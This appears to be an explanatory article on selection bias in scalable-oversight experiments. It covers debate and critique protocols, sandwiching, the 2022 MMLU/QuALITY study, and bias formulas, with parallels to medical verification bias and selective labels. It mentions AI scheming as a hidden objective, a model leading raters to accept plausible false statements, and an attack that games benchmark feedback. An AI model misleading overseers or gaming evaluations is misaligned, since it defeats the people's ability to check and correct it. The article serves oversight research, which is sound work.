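# Selection bias from choosing oversight tasks because their answers can be checked

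## Why do oversight experiments use questions with known answers?

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not reliably judge unaided. Someone who asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT for a short email can read it and see whether it will do, but a whole code base may contain bugs that even a careful reader would miss. Training also depends on people being able to tell good work from bad, because developers shape their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training pushes the model towards what the raters preferred. In the workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike pointed out that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise as AI improves. Leike expected the method to start failing once models take on work beyond that level.

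Researchers have proposed several protocols, or fixed procedures for oversight, to deal with this. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. In critique, a model points out possible faults and the supervisor checks them, because a person can usually confirm a bug more easily than find it. In assisted chat, the supervisor questions a model before deciding.

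To learn whether a protocol works, researchers give people (or weaker models standing in for people) questions that are hard for them. The participants answer some questions with the protocol and some under a simpler baseline, often with no help at all. The researchers score both sets against an answer key. The uplift is accuracy with the protocol minus accuracy with the baseline, in percentage points. If people answer 50% of questions correctly alone and 70% when they have critiques to read, the uplift is 20 points. A checkable task is one whose answers researchers can score against a key they trust.

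The judgments for which people want oversight in practice (the target judgments) often have no answer key. For example, there is none for whether a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers therefore test oversight protocols on tasks they can score and hope the results carry over. This can introduce selection bias, because these tasks may differ systematically from the target judgments in ways that make a protocol look better or worse than it would on the target judgments. The bias would remain even if every answer key were correct.

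The usual image for this is an old joke in which a man looks for something under a streetlight, far from where he lost it, because the light is better there. *Joke*, a 2013 mailing-list post by quotation researcher Garson O'Toole, identifies the earliest known printing as one in the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man searches Copley Square around midnight for a two-dollar bill he dropped on Atlantic Avenue.

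Researchers have good reason to use questions with known answers. Leike gave a simple example, in which a laboratory wants to know whether written critiques help its raters more than a chat assistant they can ask anything. Without known answers, the laboratory could find out only which kind of help the raters preferred and how sure they felt afterwards, and raters can feel sure of a wrong answer.

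### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Some tasks lack an answer key only because nobody has written one, but for others it is unclear what the right answer would be. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on a distinction from a 2024 essay by Leike and places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as saying what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

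One of Bowkis and colleagues' examples of a fuzzy task is identifying an object in a picture. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus, but hardly anyone can write down the rule they use to recognise one. A task can be fuzzy, because its criteria are hard to state, and still be easy to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues therefore added a separate term, "hard to supervise", for tasks where human judgment about whether an output is correct is systematically flawed.

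If judges make scattered mistakes, researchers can ask ten of them and take the majority answer, but this fails when the mistakes are systematic and most judges lean the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A poll of leading physicists in 1880 would have produced a confident but wrong answer key.

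Bowkis and colleagues focused mainly on research into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and identified two tasks within it that are hard to supervise. One is judging how much a proxy, such as a test of a model's honesty, reveals about behaviour in dangerous situations that nobody can safely stage. The other is combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. If ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all rest on the same assumption about how models work, a reader who counts them as ten independent results will be far too confident, even if no single paper contains a mistake. Neither task has a set of past cases with known correct answers.

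### Four kinds of task

Crisp and fuzzy tasks differ in their criteria. For designing an experiment, it is more useful to sort tasks by who can establish the right answer and when, which gives four kinds.

An overseer can check some tasks directly. Leike gave the example of chess, where a spectator who understands none of the players' strategy can still see who won. Oversight protocols add little in such cases, because ordinary feedback already works.

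Other tasks can be checked only by experts, or only later. If a supervisor reads no French, a bilingual reader can still tell whether a model has translated a letter well. Anyone can check a one-year forecast of a share price once the year has passed. In both cases, researchers can obtain an answer key even though the supervisor cannot judge the answer when the model gives it.

Other questions have a true answer that nobody can currently establish. Whether a very capable AI system is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective) is a matter of fact, but Bowkis and colleagues argued that nobody can settle it by putting the system where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens. Better instruments can make such questions answerable, and better tools for reading a model's internal workings might one day let researchers settle this one.

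Finally, some questions have no determinate answer, such as how much of one's income one should give to charity. Two people can agree on every relevant fact and still answer differently without either being mistaken. Some philosophers hold that such questions do have correct answers, but on their view nobody can establish the correct answer to the charity question, so researchers still have no answer key for it.

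Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy does not determine which of the four kinds it belongs to. An overseer can check a fuzzy task like spotting a bus, while a layperson cannot check a crisp one like a long proof. Answer keys exist only for tasks that the overseer can check and tasks that experts or later events can settle. The overseer doesn't need a protocol for the first group, so nearly every oversight experiment with a key uses tasks from the second. Target judgments include some of those tasks, but they also include questions that nobody can settle and questions that have no settled answer.

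The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has proposed a similar way to sort research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) groups fields by the tools available for evaluating their results. In "number-go-up" work, which includes much research on making AI more capable, evaluators check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science they can run an experiment. In conceptual research neither empirical tests nor formal methods help much. These classes depend on how people check an idea, not on how they came up with it. In the discussion of the essay, a reader raised an example from neuroscience, the idea that a neurotransmitter might take longer to get back into cells than to clear from the gap between them. Carlsmith replied that having this idea takes conceptual thought, but that scientists could plausibly test it if an AI system proposed it. Number-go-up work produces answer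 keys easily, and normal science produces them after a delay. Conceptual research mostly produces none, and Carlsmith suspected that this makes some alignment research unusually hard to evaluate.

### From fuzzy tasks to answer keys

Researchers did not set out to study oversight on exam questions. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead urged researchers to practise on models that already had the potential to beat some group of people at some task. The running example was health advice from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. GPT-3 had processed a vast amount of medical text, arguably enough to advise people better than strangers on Reddit would, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The problem was how people who understood less medicine than the model had absorbed could get its best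 advice out of it, and how they would know when they had succeeded.

Cotra asked for fuzzy tasks, but used the word slightly differently from the later definition. Cotra meant tasks for which no simple, automatically generated training signal is good enough. AlphaGo Zero, the program that plays Go better than any human, did not qualify, because the record of wins and losses was enough to train it. Self-driving cars mostly did not qualify either. Cotra's rule of thumb, which bears directly on answer keys, was that researchers should not be able to just write down an algorithm for what they want, and that no existing dataset should already demonstrate it. Coding met Cotra's standard, although Bowkis and colleagues later counted code for an experiment as crisp. The other suggestions, such as giving advice, writing stories and summarising research, are fuzzy on either definition.

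Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to tell whether such a project had worked. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more able than one group of people and less able than another, then look for a way to help the less able group match the judgments of the more able one. People who cannot program might train a model to write short functions as well as software engineers could. People fluent only in English might use a dictionary to train one to translate into French. The experts serve as the answer key, so the plan included a way of scoring from the beginning. Unlike a printed list of answers, though, experts can also score a piece of advice or a story.

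John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the proposal, argued for insisting on such an outside check out of worry that people cannot reliably evaluate outcomes. If raters are the only measure of success, training produces outputs that look good to raters, whether or not they are good. Wentworth expected any project judged entirely by human feedback to be useless at best. Such projects would also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because whatever pleases raters tends to please investors and engineers too. Wentworth thought sandwiching was the most promising part of the proposal because it dealt with this failure, provided that the experts stayed completely out of the training process and supplied no data to it. Cotra agreed with that condition and regretted not having stressed it more.

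Wentworth and Cotra disagreed about how hard the problem was. Wentworth saw an 80% chance that nobody would solve sandwiching in a way that carries across subjects without major conceptual progress. He compared the problem to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. Together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert would, and centuries of practice have not closed the gap. Cotra replied that researchers had made little effort on the problem so far and did not yet know whether it was easy or very hard. Both saw value in an independent check, and Wentworth's argument for one is strong, because a protocol that makes people more persuadable would score well on any measure that consists of asking them.

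In the same discussion, another commenter was pessimistic about sandwiching for moral questions. If the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the chosen experts mostly support a right to it, matching the experts' verdicts does not show good oversight, because the groups differ in values and neither is defective. Sandwiching needs a subject in which one group clearly knows better, as doctors do about medicine, which is not true of charity or abortion. Wentworth did not regard disagreements over values as a particularly important problem for safety. Even so, the need for a more knowledgeable group excludes these judgments from the experiments at the design stage.

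A later post turned Cotra's idea into a checklist for choosing projects. A project needed an "aligned metric", meaning a trustworthy way to tell whether it had succeeded, based on experts or another source of ground truth. It also needed a model able to outperform the people training it, headroom (plenty of room to improve on the obvious methods), and a natural plan of attack. The post then rated a sample project in which labellers would train a model to answer questions about a long document while each saw only snippets of about 200 tokens. People who had read the whole document would judge the answers. The metric scored highest, with five points out of five, and the plan scored four. The model's advantage scored three because it came from an artificial limit on what the labellers could see. Headroom scored lowest, with two.

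Rohin Shah, who summarized such work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, observed that the new criteria put less emphasis on fuzzy tasks because aligned metrics for them are hard to find. Shah did not think the two aims conflicted, since someone working on a fuzzy task would still want the best metric available. In practice, though, a researcher who starts from the metric will begin with tasks that already have one.

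### Real, hard and scoreable

Leike's talk explains why researchers cannot simply pick better tasks. To measure progress, Leike wanted tasks with three properties. They should come from the real world, so that researchers measure something that matters. They should be hard enough that people need assistance to evaluate the answers. And they should have some kind of ground truth, so that researchers can tell whether the assistance helped.

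The properties conflict because if people cannot evaluate the answers to a real question, nobody can write the answer key. Leike gave the example of economic policy, where he doubted that anyone has a good way to tell what is good. Researchers can get a key by giving up either difficulty or realism. They can choose questions that people can evaluate, but ordinary feedback would have worked for those. Or they can take a question with a settled answer and make it artificially hard, by hiding the source text or setting a time limit, which makes the task less realistic. Leike suggested taking real answers and planting flaws in them.

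Sandwiching has all three properties only in a relative sense, because the task is hard for the participants but manageable for the people who score it. Medical questions, for example, are real, and doctors can judge answers that laypeople cannot. Leike accepted sandwiching as a way to build a measure but noted that it works only where there are experts one can trust. Bowkis and colleagues called such cases "relative hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" and were more worried about tasks that are hard for everyone.

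Research on AI capabilities has run into the same shortage. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks such as HCAST, a collection of software tasks, contain too few fuzzy tasks and may therefore overestimate how well models handle long projects. Fuzzy tasks are hard to include because someone has to read each answer, which takes longer the more complicated the work is. The post proposes collecting tasks from software engineers as they do their ordinary jobs, because an engineer who has just finished a piece of work can check another version of it much faster than an outsider could. This would help when competent judges are short of time, but not when no competent judge exists.

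### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), a team at the AI company Anthropic working with the data-labelling firm Surge AI, made the first attempt at sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They described the full design more exactly than Cotra had. They called a model capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as a modest amount of further training on good examples, would make it perform well. They called it misaligned if it was capable in this sense but performed poorly when simply asked to do the task. Non-experts try to close that gap using only a scalable oversight technique. They stop when they believe they have succeeded, and experts examine the result only after that. The purpose is to find techniques that work on the first attempt, without the experts' verdict, because with future systems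 there may be no experts to ask.

The team's experiment relaxed this design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but could not train or alter it. And instead of using experts, the team chose a task with an existing test set and scored participants against its labels. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that both changes limit what the experiment can show, but thought it most productive to start with them and remove them as promising techniques emerged. Replacing experts with labels mattered more for task selection, because an expert can read free-form medical advice and say what is wrong with it, whereas labels exist only for fixed-format questions that somebody has already settled.

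The team used two datasets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of multiple-choice questions from practice tests for high-school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer these after reading the story, which usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the team made the task hard by allowing only five minutes per question. Both were existing public datasets with settled answers, which Cotra's rule of thumb had advised against using.

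Five people worked on each dataset, and each answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant trained to be helpful. Participants could question it however they liked and restart the conversation when they suspected it had gone wrong. For every question they chose one of four answers and marked their confidence on a five-step scale, and the team then showed them the correct answer. Bowman and colleagues conceded that real oversight would offer no such feedback, and that providing it removed one of the main difficulties, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to trust. They found little sign that participants learned from the feedback, as accuracy improved by 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

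The team excluded one participant from each group's results. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unassisted, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants beat the model's best result, so they did not fit the sandwiching design, which requires participants who do worse than the model without help. The team noted that excluding them makes it harder to observe cases in which assistance fails to help. Later researchers reexamined the data to ask how much the remaining participants had already known.

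| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, plain question | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

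The average participant gained about 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY from talking to the model, and beat the model's own best score by about 10 points on each. With only 100 questions in each condition, these figures could easily be off by a few points, but the uplift is too large to be explained by which questions came up. The evidence that the model outperformed non-experts is weaker on MMLU than on QuALITY, because the four unassisted people on MMLU matched the model's best result when they pooled their answers, weighted by confidence. Assisted people still scored below the expert estimates. The QuALITY estimate comes from people who read the stories without a time limit, while the MMLU estimate is a guess by the dataset's creators at how a committee of specialists would do.

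On MMLU, access to the model raised participants' average confidence by 26 points, from 54% to 80%, but raised their accuracy by only 18 points. The pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 assisted MMLU questions, and it was right on 81% of those. Bowman and colleagues described participants accepting false statements from the model because the statements sounded plausible and the participants knew too little to catch them. Without an answer key, the team would have seen confidence rise sharply but could not have told how much of the rise was justified. This is Wentworth's concern on a small scale, and it is strong evidence that oversight experiments need some independent check.

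In the same experiment, participants working on QuALITY reported that the model helped more with factual questions than with interpretive ones. When asked for a story's message, it tended to invent details or read too much into faint hints in the text. Their most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then look it up in the story, which works only when a passage can settle the question. QuALITY's answer key does cover some interpretive questions, but each has four options and one correct choice, so even these are more constrained than an open question about what a story means.

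Bowman and colleagues listed "the controlled, relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limits of their results. They added that such questions are fairly common on the web, so the model had already had a kind of training for the task, whereas oversight will matter most when people ask models for something unlike their training. The figures support their claim that the sandwiching design is workable on existing datasets, but the experiment could not measure how the same people would have done on questions without four options.

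### Testbeds since 2022

Later experiments got known answers from other sources. Around the time of the Anthropic study, Leike's group gave people model-written critiques of summaries, including summaries in which a person had hidden a subtle flaw, and found that readers with critiques spotted more flaws. From 2023, several groups reused QuALITY for debate by showing the story to the debaters but not the judge.

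Weak-to-strong generalization experiments test training instead of judging. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measure how far it surpasses that supervisor. Burns and colleagues (2023), cited by Bowkis and colleagues, introduced a measure called "performance gap recovered", which is the strong model's improvement as a fraction of what training on correct labels would have achieved. Computing it therefore requires those labels. By 2026 AI agents were doing such research themselves and optimising against metrics that people had defined, in work that Bowkis and colleagues credit to Wen and colleagues.

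Bowkis and colleagues proposed two further sources of answers for tasks closer to the ones that worried them. Experts can score work that non-experts cannot judge, whereas the 2022 study used labels in place of experts. Researchers can also use finished research projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ends, so the model must reach its judgment without having read the outcome.

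| Testbed | Date | What makes it scoreable |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a hidden flaw, read with critiques (Leike's group) | 2022 | The person who inserted the flaw recorded it |
| Debates about a story that the judge cannot read | from 2023 | The dataset has a key, and any reader of the full story can check it |
| Strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels (Burns and colleagues) | 2023 | Researchers hold the correct labels and keep them out of the training |
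| AI agents searching for better weak-to-strong methods (Wen and colleagues) | 2026 | A metric that people defined in advance scores each method |
| Work that only experts can judge (Bowkis and colleagues) | proposed 2026 | Experts evaluate it after the non-experts have finished |
| Finished research newer than the model's training data (Bowkis and colleagues) | proposed 2026 | The completed project supplies the result |

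## How can choosing checkable tasks distort a result?

An oversight experiment measures uplift on tasks that somebody can score. A laboratory that wants to use the protocol cares about the average uplift over all its target judgments, and only some share of them, *p*, is checkable. Let Uc be the protocol's average uplift on the checkable judgments and Uu its average uplift on the rest. The true uplift is the average of the two, weighted by how common each sort of judgment is:

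true uplift = *p* × Uc + (1 − *p*) × Uu

The experiment reports Uc. Subtracting the true uplift from Uc gives the bias:

bias = (1 − *p*) × (Uc − Uu)

Suppose one target judgment in five is checkable, and a protocol adds 15 points on those and 3 points on the others. The true uplift is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 points, so a researcher who reports 15 makes the protocol look almost three times as useful as it is. Testing more checkable questions would not reduce this error.

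The bias is large only when many of the target judgments can't be checked and the protocol works differently on them. If nine in ten judgments were checkable, the same 12-point gap between Uc and Uu would bias the result by only 1.2 points.

The formula assumes that the test tasks fairly represent the checkable target judgments, but they often don't. For example, the exam questions in MMLU have an answer key, but few people want help overseeing exam answers. Any difference between uplift on the test tasks and uplift on the checkable target judgments adds to the error. Researchers can at least measure that difference, because both sets of tasks have answer keys.

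### Which way the bias runs

The bias can be negative. If people already answer 95% of the checkable questions correctly without help, no protocol can add more than 5 points there, while the uncheckable questions may leave far more room for improvement. With Uc at 4, Uu at 12 and *p* still at 0.2, the true uplift is 10.4 points and the experiment understates it by 6.4. The laboratory might then abandon a useful protocol.

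Choosing checkable tasks causes no bias when the average uplift is the same on checkable and uncheckable judgments, as it would be if checkability were unrelated to uplift. Suppose a hospital has a thousand hard diagnostic questions and enough money for specialists to answer two hundred. If it picks the two hundred by lottery, whether a question has an answer key is unrelated to its content, so the uplift on those two hundred is a fair estimate for all thousand. But few answer keys come about this way. A question usually has a key because experts agree on the answer, a document settles it, or later events have resolved it, and any of these could also make the question easier to oversee.

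### How the better protocol can lose

Laboratories often care less about the exact uplift than about which protocol to adopt. Suppose the protocol above, A, has a rival, B, that adds 10 points on checkable judgments and 8 on the rest. On the testbed, A adds 15 points and B adds 10. In use, B's true uplift is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4 points, against 5.4 for A, so a team that chose by the test would pick the worse protocol.

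Which protocol is better depends on *p*. A and B tie when exactly half of the target judgments are checkable, and A is better only above that point. The ranking is wrong here because the two scores are too high by different amounts, 9.6 points for A and 1.6 for B. If both scores had been too high by the same amount, the ranking would have been right.

Comparisons between protocols are therefore safer than single figures when the protocols depend on checkability to about the same degree, and riskier when they do not. A protocol built around the quotation trick that Bowman and colleagues' participants used on QuALITY could easily resemble protocol A, because the trick needs a passage that settles the question.

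### What researchers can conclude from the scores

Nobody can measure Uu directly, but its possible values are limited. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) explains partial identification, a method for drawing conclusions from incomplete data. Researchers work out every value consistent with what they observed and with the assumptions they can defend, then report the whole range.

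Accuracy runs from 0 to 100%, so uplift on the uncheckable judgments could in principle be anywhere from −100 to 100 points. In the example, the checkable judgments contribute 0.2 × 15 = 3 points to the true uplift, and the others contribute between −80 and 80. The true uplift therefore lies between −77 and 83 points, so a researcher cannot conclude from the scores alone that the protocol helps. The researcher would also have to believe that it lowers people's accuracy on the uncheckable judgments by less than 3.75 points.

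Testing more checkable tasks would reduce the random error in Uc but would not narrow the range, because the width of 160 points comes entirely from the share of judgments that nobody scored. Manski calls this an identification problem, one that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Only further assumptions about Uu can narrow the range.

| Assumption about uplift on uncheckable judgments | Range for Uu | Range for true uplift |
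|---|---|---|
| None | −100 to 100 | −77 to 83 |
| The protocol never makes people less accurate on average | 0 to 100 | 3 to 83 |
| It does no harm there, and helps no more than on checkable judgments | 0 to 15 | 3 to 15 |
| Its uplift is within 5 points of Uc | 10 to 20 | 11 to 19 |
| Its uplift equals Uc | 15 | 15 |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. In the example, Uu is really 3 and the true uplift is 5.4. The first three ranges contain that uplift, but the last two, which look the most informative, are wrong.

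Experiments on checkable tasks alone can't test the assumption that Uu is within 5 points of Uc, because people would get the same scores on those tasks whether Uu were 3, 15 or 27. Bowkis and colleagues made the same point about training. If nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure how well a skill generalises to it.

Researchers can test the related claim that uplift is similar across different sorts of checkable task. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, uplift was about 10 points larger on QuALITY than on MMLU. The comparison is rough, because different people worked on each dataset and only QuALITY had a time limit. Still, if uplift can differ by 10 points between two datasets with answer keys, there is little reason to assume that uplift on judgments without keys falls within 5 points of the measured uplift.

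Such assumptions are still useful if researchers state them. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) computes ranges for a new population under explicit limits on how far it may differ from those that experimenters studied. The same limit can narrow the range greatly for one population and leave it wide for another. In the example, the 5-point assumption gives a range 8 points wide when a fifth of the judgments are checkable and 1 point wide when nine-tenths are.

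A researcher who reports Uc as the protocol's uplift, without qualification, is in effect making the assumption in the last row of the table. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and that researchers make it because audiences reward exact answers. An oversight experiment can have excellent internal validity, so that its findings are sound for the tasks it used, but poor external validity, so that they don't extend to the judgments people care about. Manski criticises economists who respond to this difficulty by switching to a question they can answer precisely, and compares them to the man in the joke who looks for his lost key under the street lamp because that is where the light is.

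### Judgments with no answer

These ranges depend on every judgment having a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. A patient who drops out of a medical trial either recovers or does not, so the missing outcome is a definite fact, as is whether an AI system is scheming. But the last of the four kinds of task consists of questions with no determinate answer. Accuracy and uplift are undefined for these questions, so Uu has no value, rather than an unknown one between −100 and 100.

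The formula therefore applies only to judgments that have answers. Suppose that 20% of a laboratory's target judgments are checkable, 50% have answers that nobody can establish and 30% have no answer. With the same uplifts of 15 and 3 points, the true uplift over the first two groups is (0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 0.7, or about 6.4 points. For the remaining 30%, the laboratory needs some measure other than accuracy. Counting their uplift as zero would be a decision about what to value, with no support in the data.

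### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers met a similar problem when measuring the accuracy of diagnostic tests. The definitive check for a disease is often invasive, so doctors mostly use it on patients whose first test suggested disease. Accuracy estimates based only on patients who had the definitive check suffer from verification bias. Reviews cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found this bias unrecognised in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and present in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

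Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 people screened for cancer by imaging. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan looks normal for the other 400, and only 40 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and correctly cleared 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

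In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that estimates what biopsies would have found in the people who did not have one. Two-thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, so the method assumes that about 67 of all 100 with abnormal scans did. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 of all 400 with normal scans. By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of about 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and its specificity rises to 91%. The uncorrected figures overstated the scan's sensitivity and understated its specificity.

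The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, nothing related to the disease influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors sent some patients with normal scans for biopsy after feeling a lump, the one-in-eight rate would be too high for the patients with normal scans who had no biopsy.

Oversight researchers can correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks by reweighting the results for each type of task. Suppose a testbed contains 80% factual questions, where a protocol adds 20 points, and 20% interpretive ones, where it adds 5. The testbed's average uplift is 17 points. If the target judgments are 30% factual and 70% interpretive, reweighting gives 9.5 points. This works as long as the testbed contains some interpretive questions, and checkable and uncheckable interpretive questions would show the same uplift.

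The method fails on the second condition. Cronin and Vickers found that the corrected sensitivity depended heavily on the few people with normal scans who had biopsies. Five of those 40 people had cancer. If only one had, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and if none had, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which doctors verified 10%. The corrected measure of the test's accuracy averaged 0.758, close to the true value of 0.750, but the middle 95% of simulations ranged from 0.577, a nearly useless test, to 0.860, a good one.

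If nobody with a normal scan had a biopsy, the correction would require dividing zero by zero. Oversight researchers have the same problem with judgments that nobody can check. Doctors can solve it by ordering biopsies for some patients with normal scans. Researchers can similarly pay for answers to a sample of judgments that are expensive to check, but no amount of money will get them answers to judgments that nobody can settle.

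### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) later named a related problem that machine-learning researchers face when they compare algorithms with human decision-makers. Its main example is bail. Researchers can learn whether a defendant fails to appear in court only if a judge releases that defendant. If an algorithm recommends releasing people whom judges detained, nobody can see how those people would have behaved. The judge's decision, which the algorithm is supposed to improve on, also determines which cases have a known outcome.

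The paper's solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose cases reach judges at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter judge releases 80. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and treat the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest as detained. That leaves 80 released defendants whose outcomes are all known, and researchers can compare their failure rate with the failure rate of the stricter judge's 80.

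Randomised trials offer a more general approach. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes assigning AI advice to human decision-makers at random. A commentary on that paper, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), uses lending as an example, since a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them.

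Suppose loan officers working alone approve 60 of every 100 applicants, of whom 6 default and 54 repay. Officers with AI advice approve 70, of whom 5 default and 65 repay. An officer errs by approving someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid. Nobody knows R, the number of applicants per 100 who would repay if approved, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups. Officers alone make 6 + (R − 54) errors per 100 applicants, and officers with advice make 5 + (R − 65). R cancels when we subtract, so advice prevents 12 errors per 100 applicants.

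When accepting a model's output reveals whether it was any good, researchers could assign supervisors at random to an oversight protocol or to the baseline and calculate the uplift without learning how the rejected outputs would have done. For example, faults in an accepted software patch may show up in use, while a rejected patch never runs. The approach assumes that how a patch performs depends only on whether a supervisor accepts it, not on how the supervisor decided. It doesn't help with a judgment such as whether a research result bears on the safety of a future system, because accepting that result does not show whether it was true.

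Contraction fails on such judgments for the same reason. It needs outcomes revealed by a lenient judge's decisions, and no judge's decisions can reveal the answer to a question that nobody can settle.

Another standard remedy gives extra weight to scored cases that resemble the unscored ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that this requires every kind of case to have some chance of being scored. Some defendants are ineligible for bail, so data on released defendants include nobody like them, and an algorithm can learn nothing about them without further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also needs this condition to obtain exact estimates, and it needs labels to be missing at random given the recorded information.

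De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling the gap with expert agreement, so that where experts almost always make the same decision, researchers treat it as the correct answer. They tried this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each child, and thought it reasonable where the decision-makers know their field well. It is also reasonable for some oversight tasks, but not for hard-to-supervise ones, because experts may agree on a mistake, as physicists did about the aether. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared misconceptions to future work.

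A medical study shows how badly a system can do on cases that nobody checked. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) which patients would need a blocked artery reopened. The models learned only from patients who had undergone catheterisation, the invasive test that finds blockages. Each model's score was how often it ranked a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, so 0.5 is chance. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious heart problems within 30 days, which is below chance.

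Schubert and colleagues' explanation is based on how doctors choose whom to test. A patient whose recording looks normal is likely to have catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms. A normal recording can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model may learn to treat it as a warning sign, even though it usually means that nothing is wrong in untested patients.

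Nobody knows which untested patients had blockages, so the two scores measure different outcomes, and that difference could explain part of the drop. But models trained on heart attacks that leave clear traces on the recording scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients, which shows that electrocardiograms carry useful information about that outcome. In the team's simulations, weighting patients by what their recordings showed did not prevent the reversal, but weighting them by their true chance of being tested did, because that chance reflected information that doctors had and the model lacked. Reweighting oversight tasks by subject or length could fail in the same way if something researchers did not record explains why some questions have answer keys.

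### Tuning a protocol on the testbed

The bias formula treats a protocol as fixed before testing. In practice, developers test a version, change it and test again on the same tasks. This adds a second bias, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose a team tries 20 versions, each with a true uplift of 15 points on the testbed, and random error gives each measurement a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured uplift will average about 20.6 points. On new questions of the same kind, that version would average 15 points.

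The size of this effect is easier to measure in ordinary machine learning, where researchers can compare results on old and new data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of training settings and chose the best one twice, once using separate validation data and once using the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs in 20 of the 24 pairings of model and benchmark in the main analysis. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, both methods chose the same settings in nearly half the runs. The ranking of models barely changed.

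Those runs involved a few random tries and no attempt to exploit the test. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied a deliberate attack, which made thousands of submissions to four language-model benchmarks and used the feedback to build a final entry. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When it revealed task-by-task results for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

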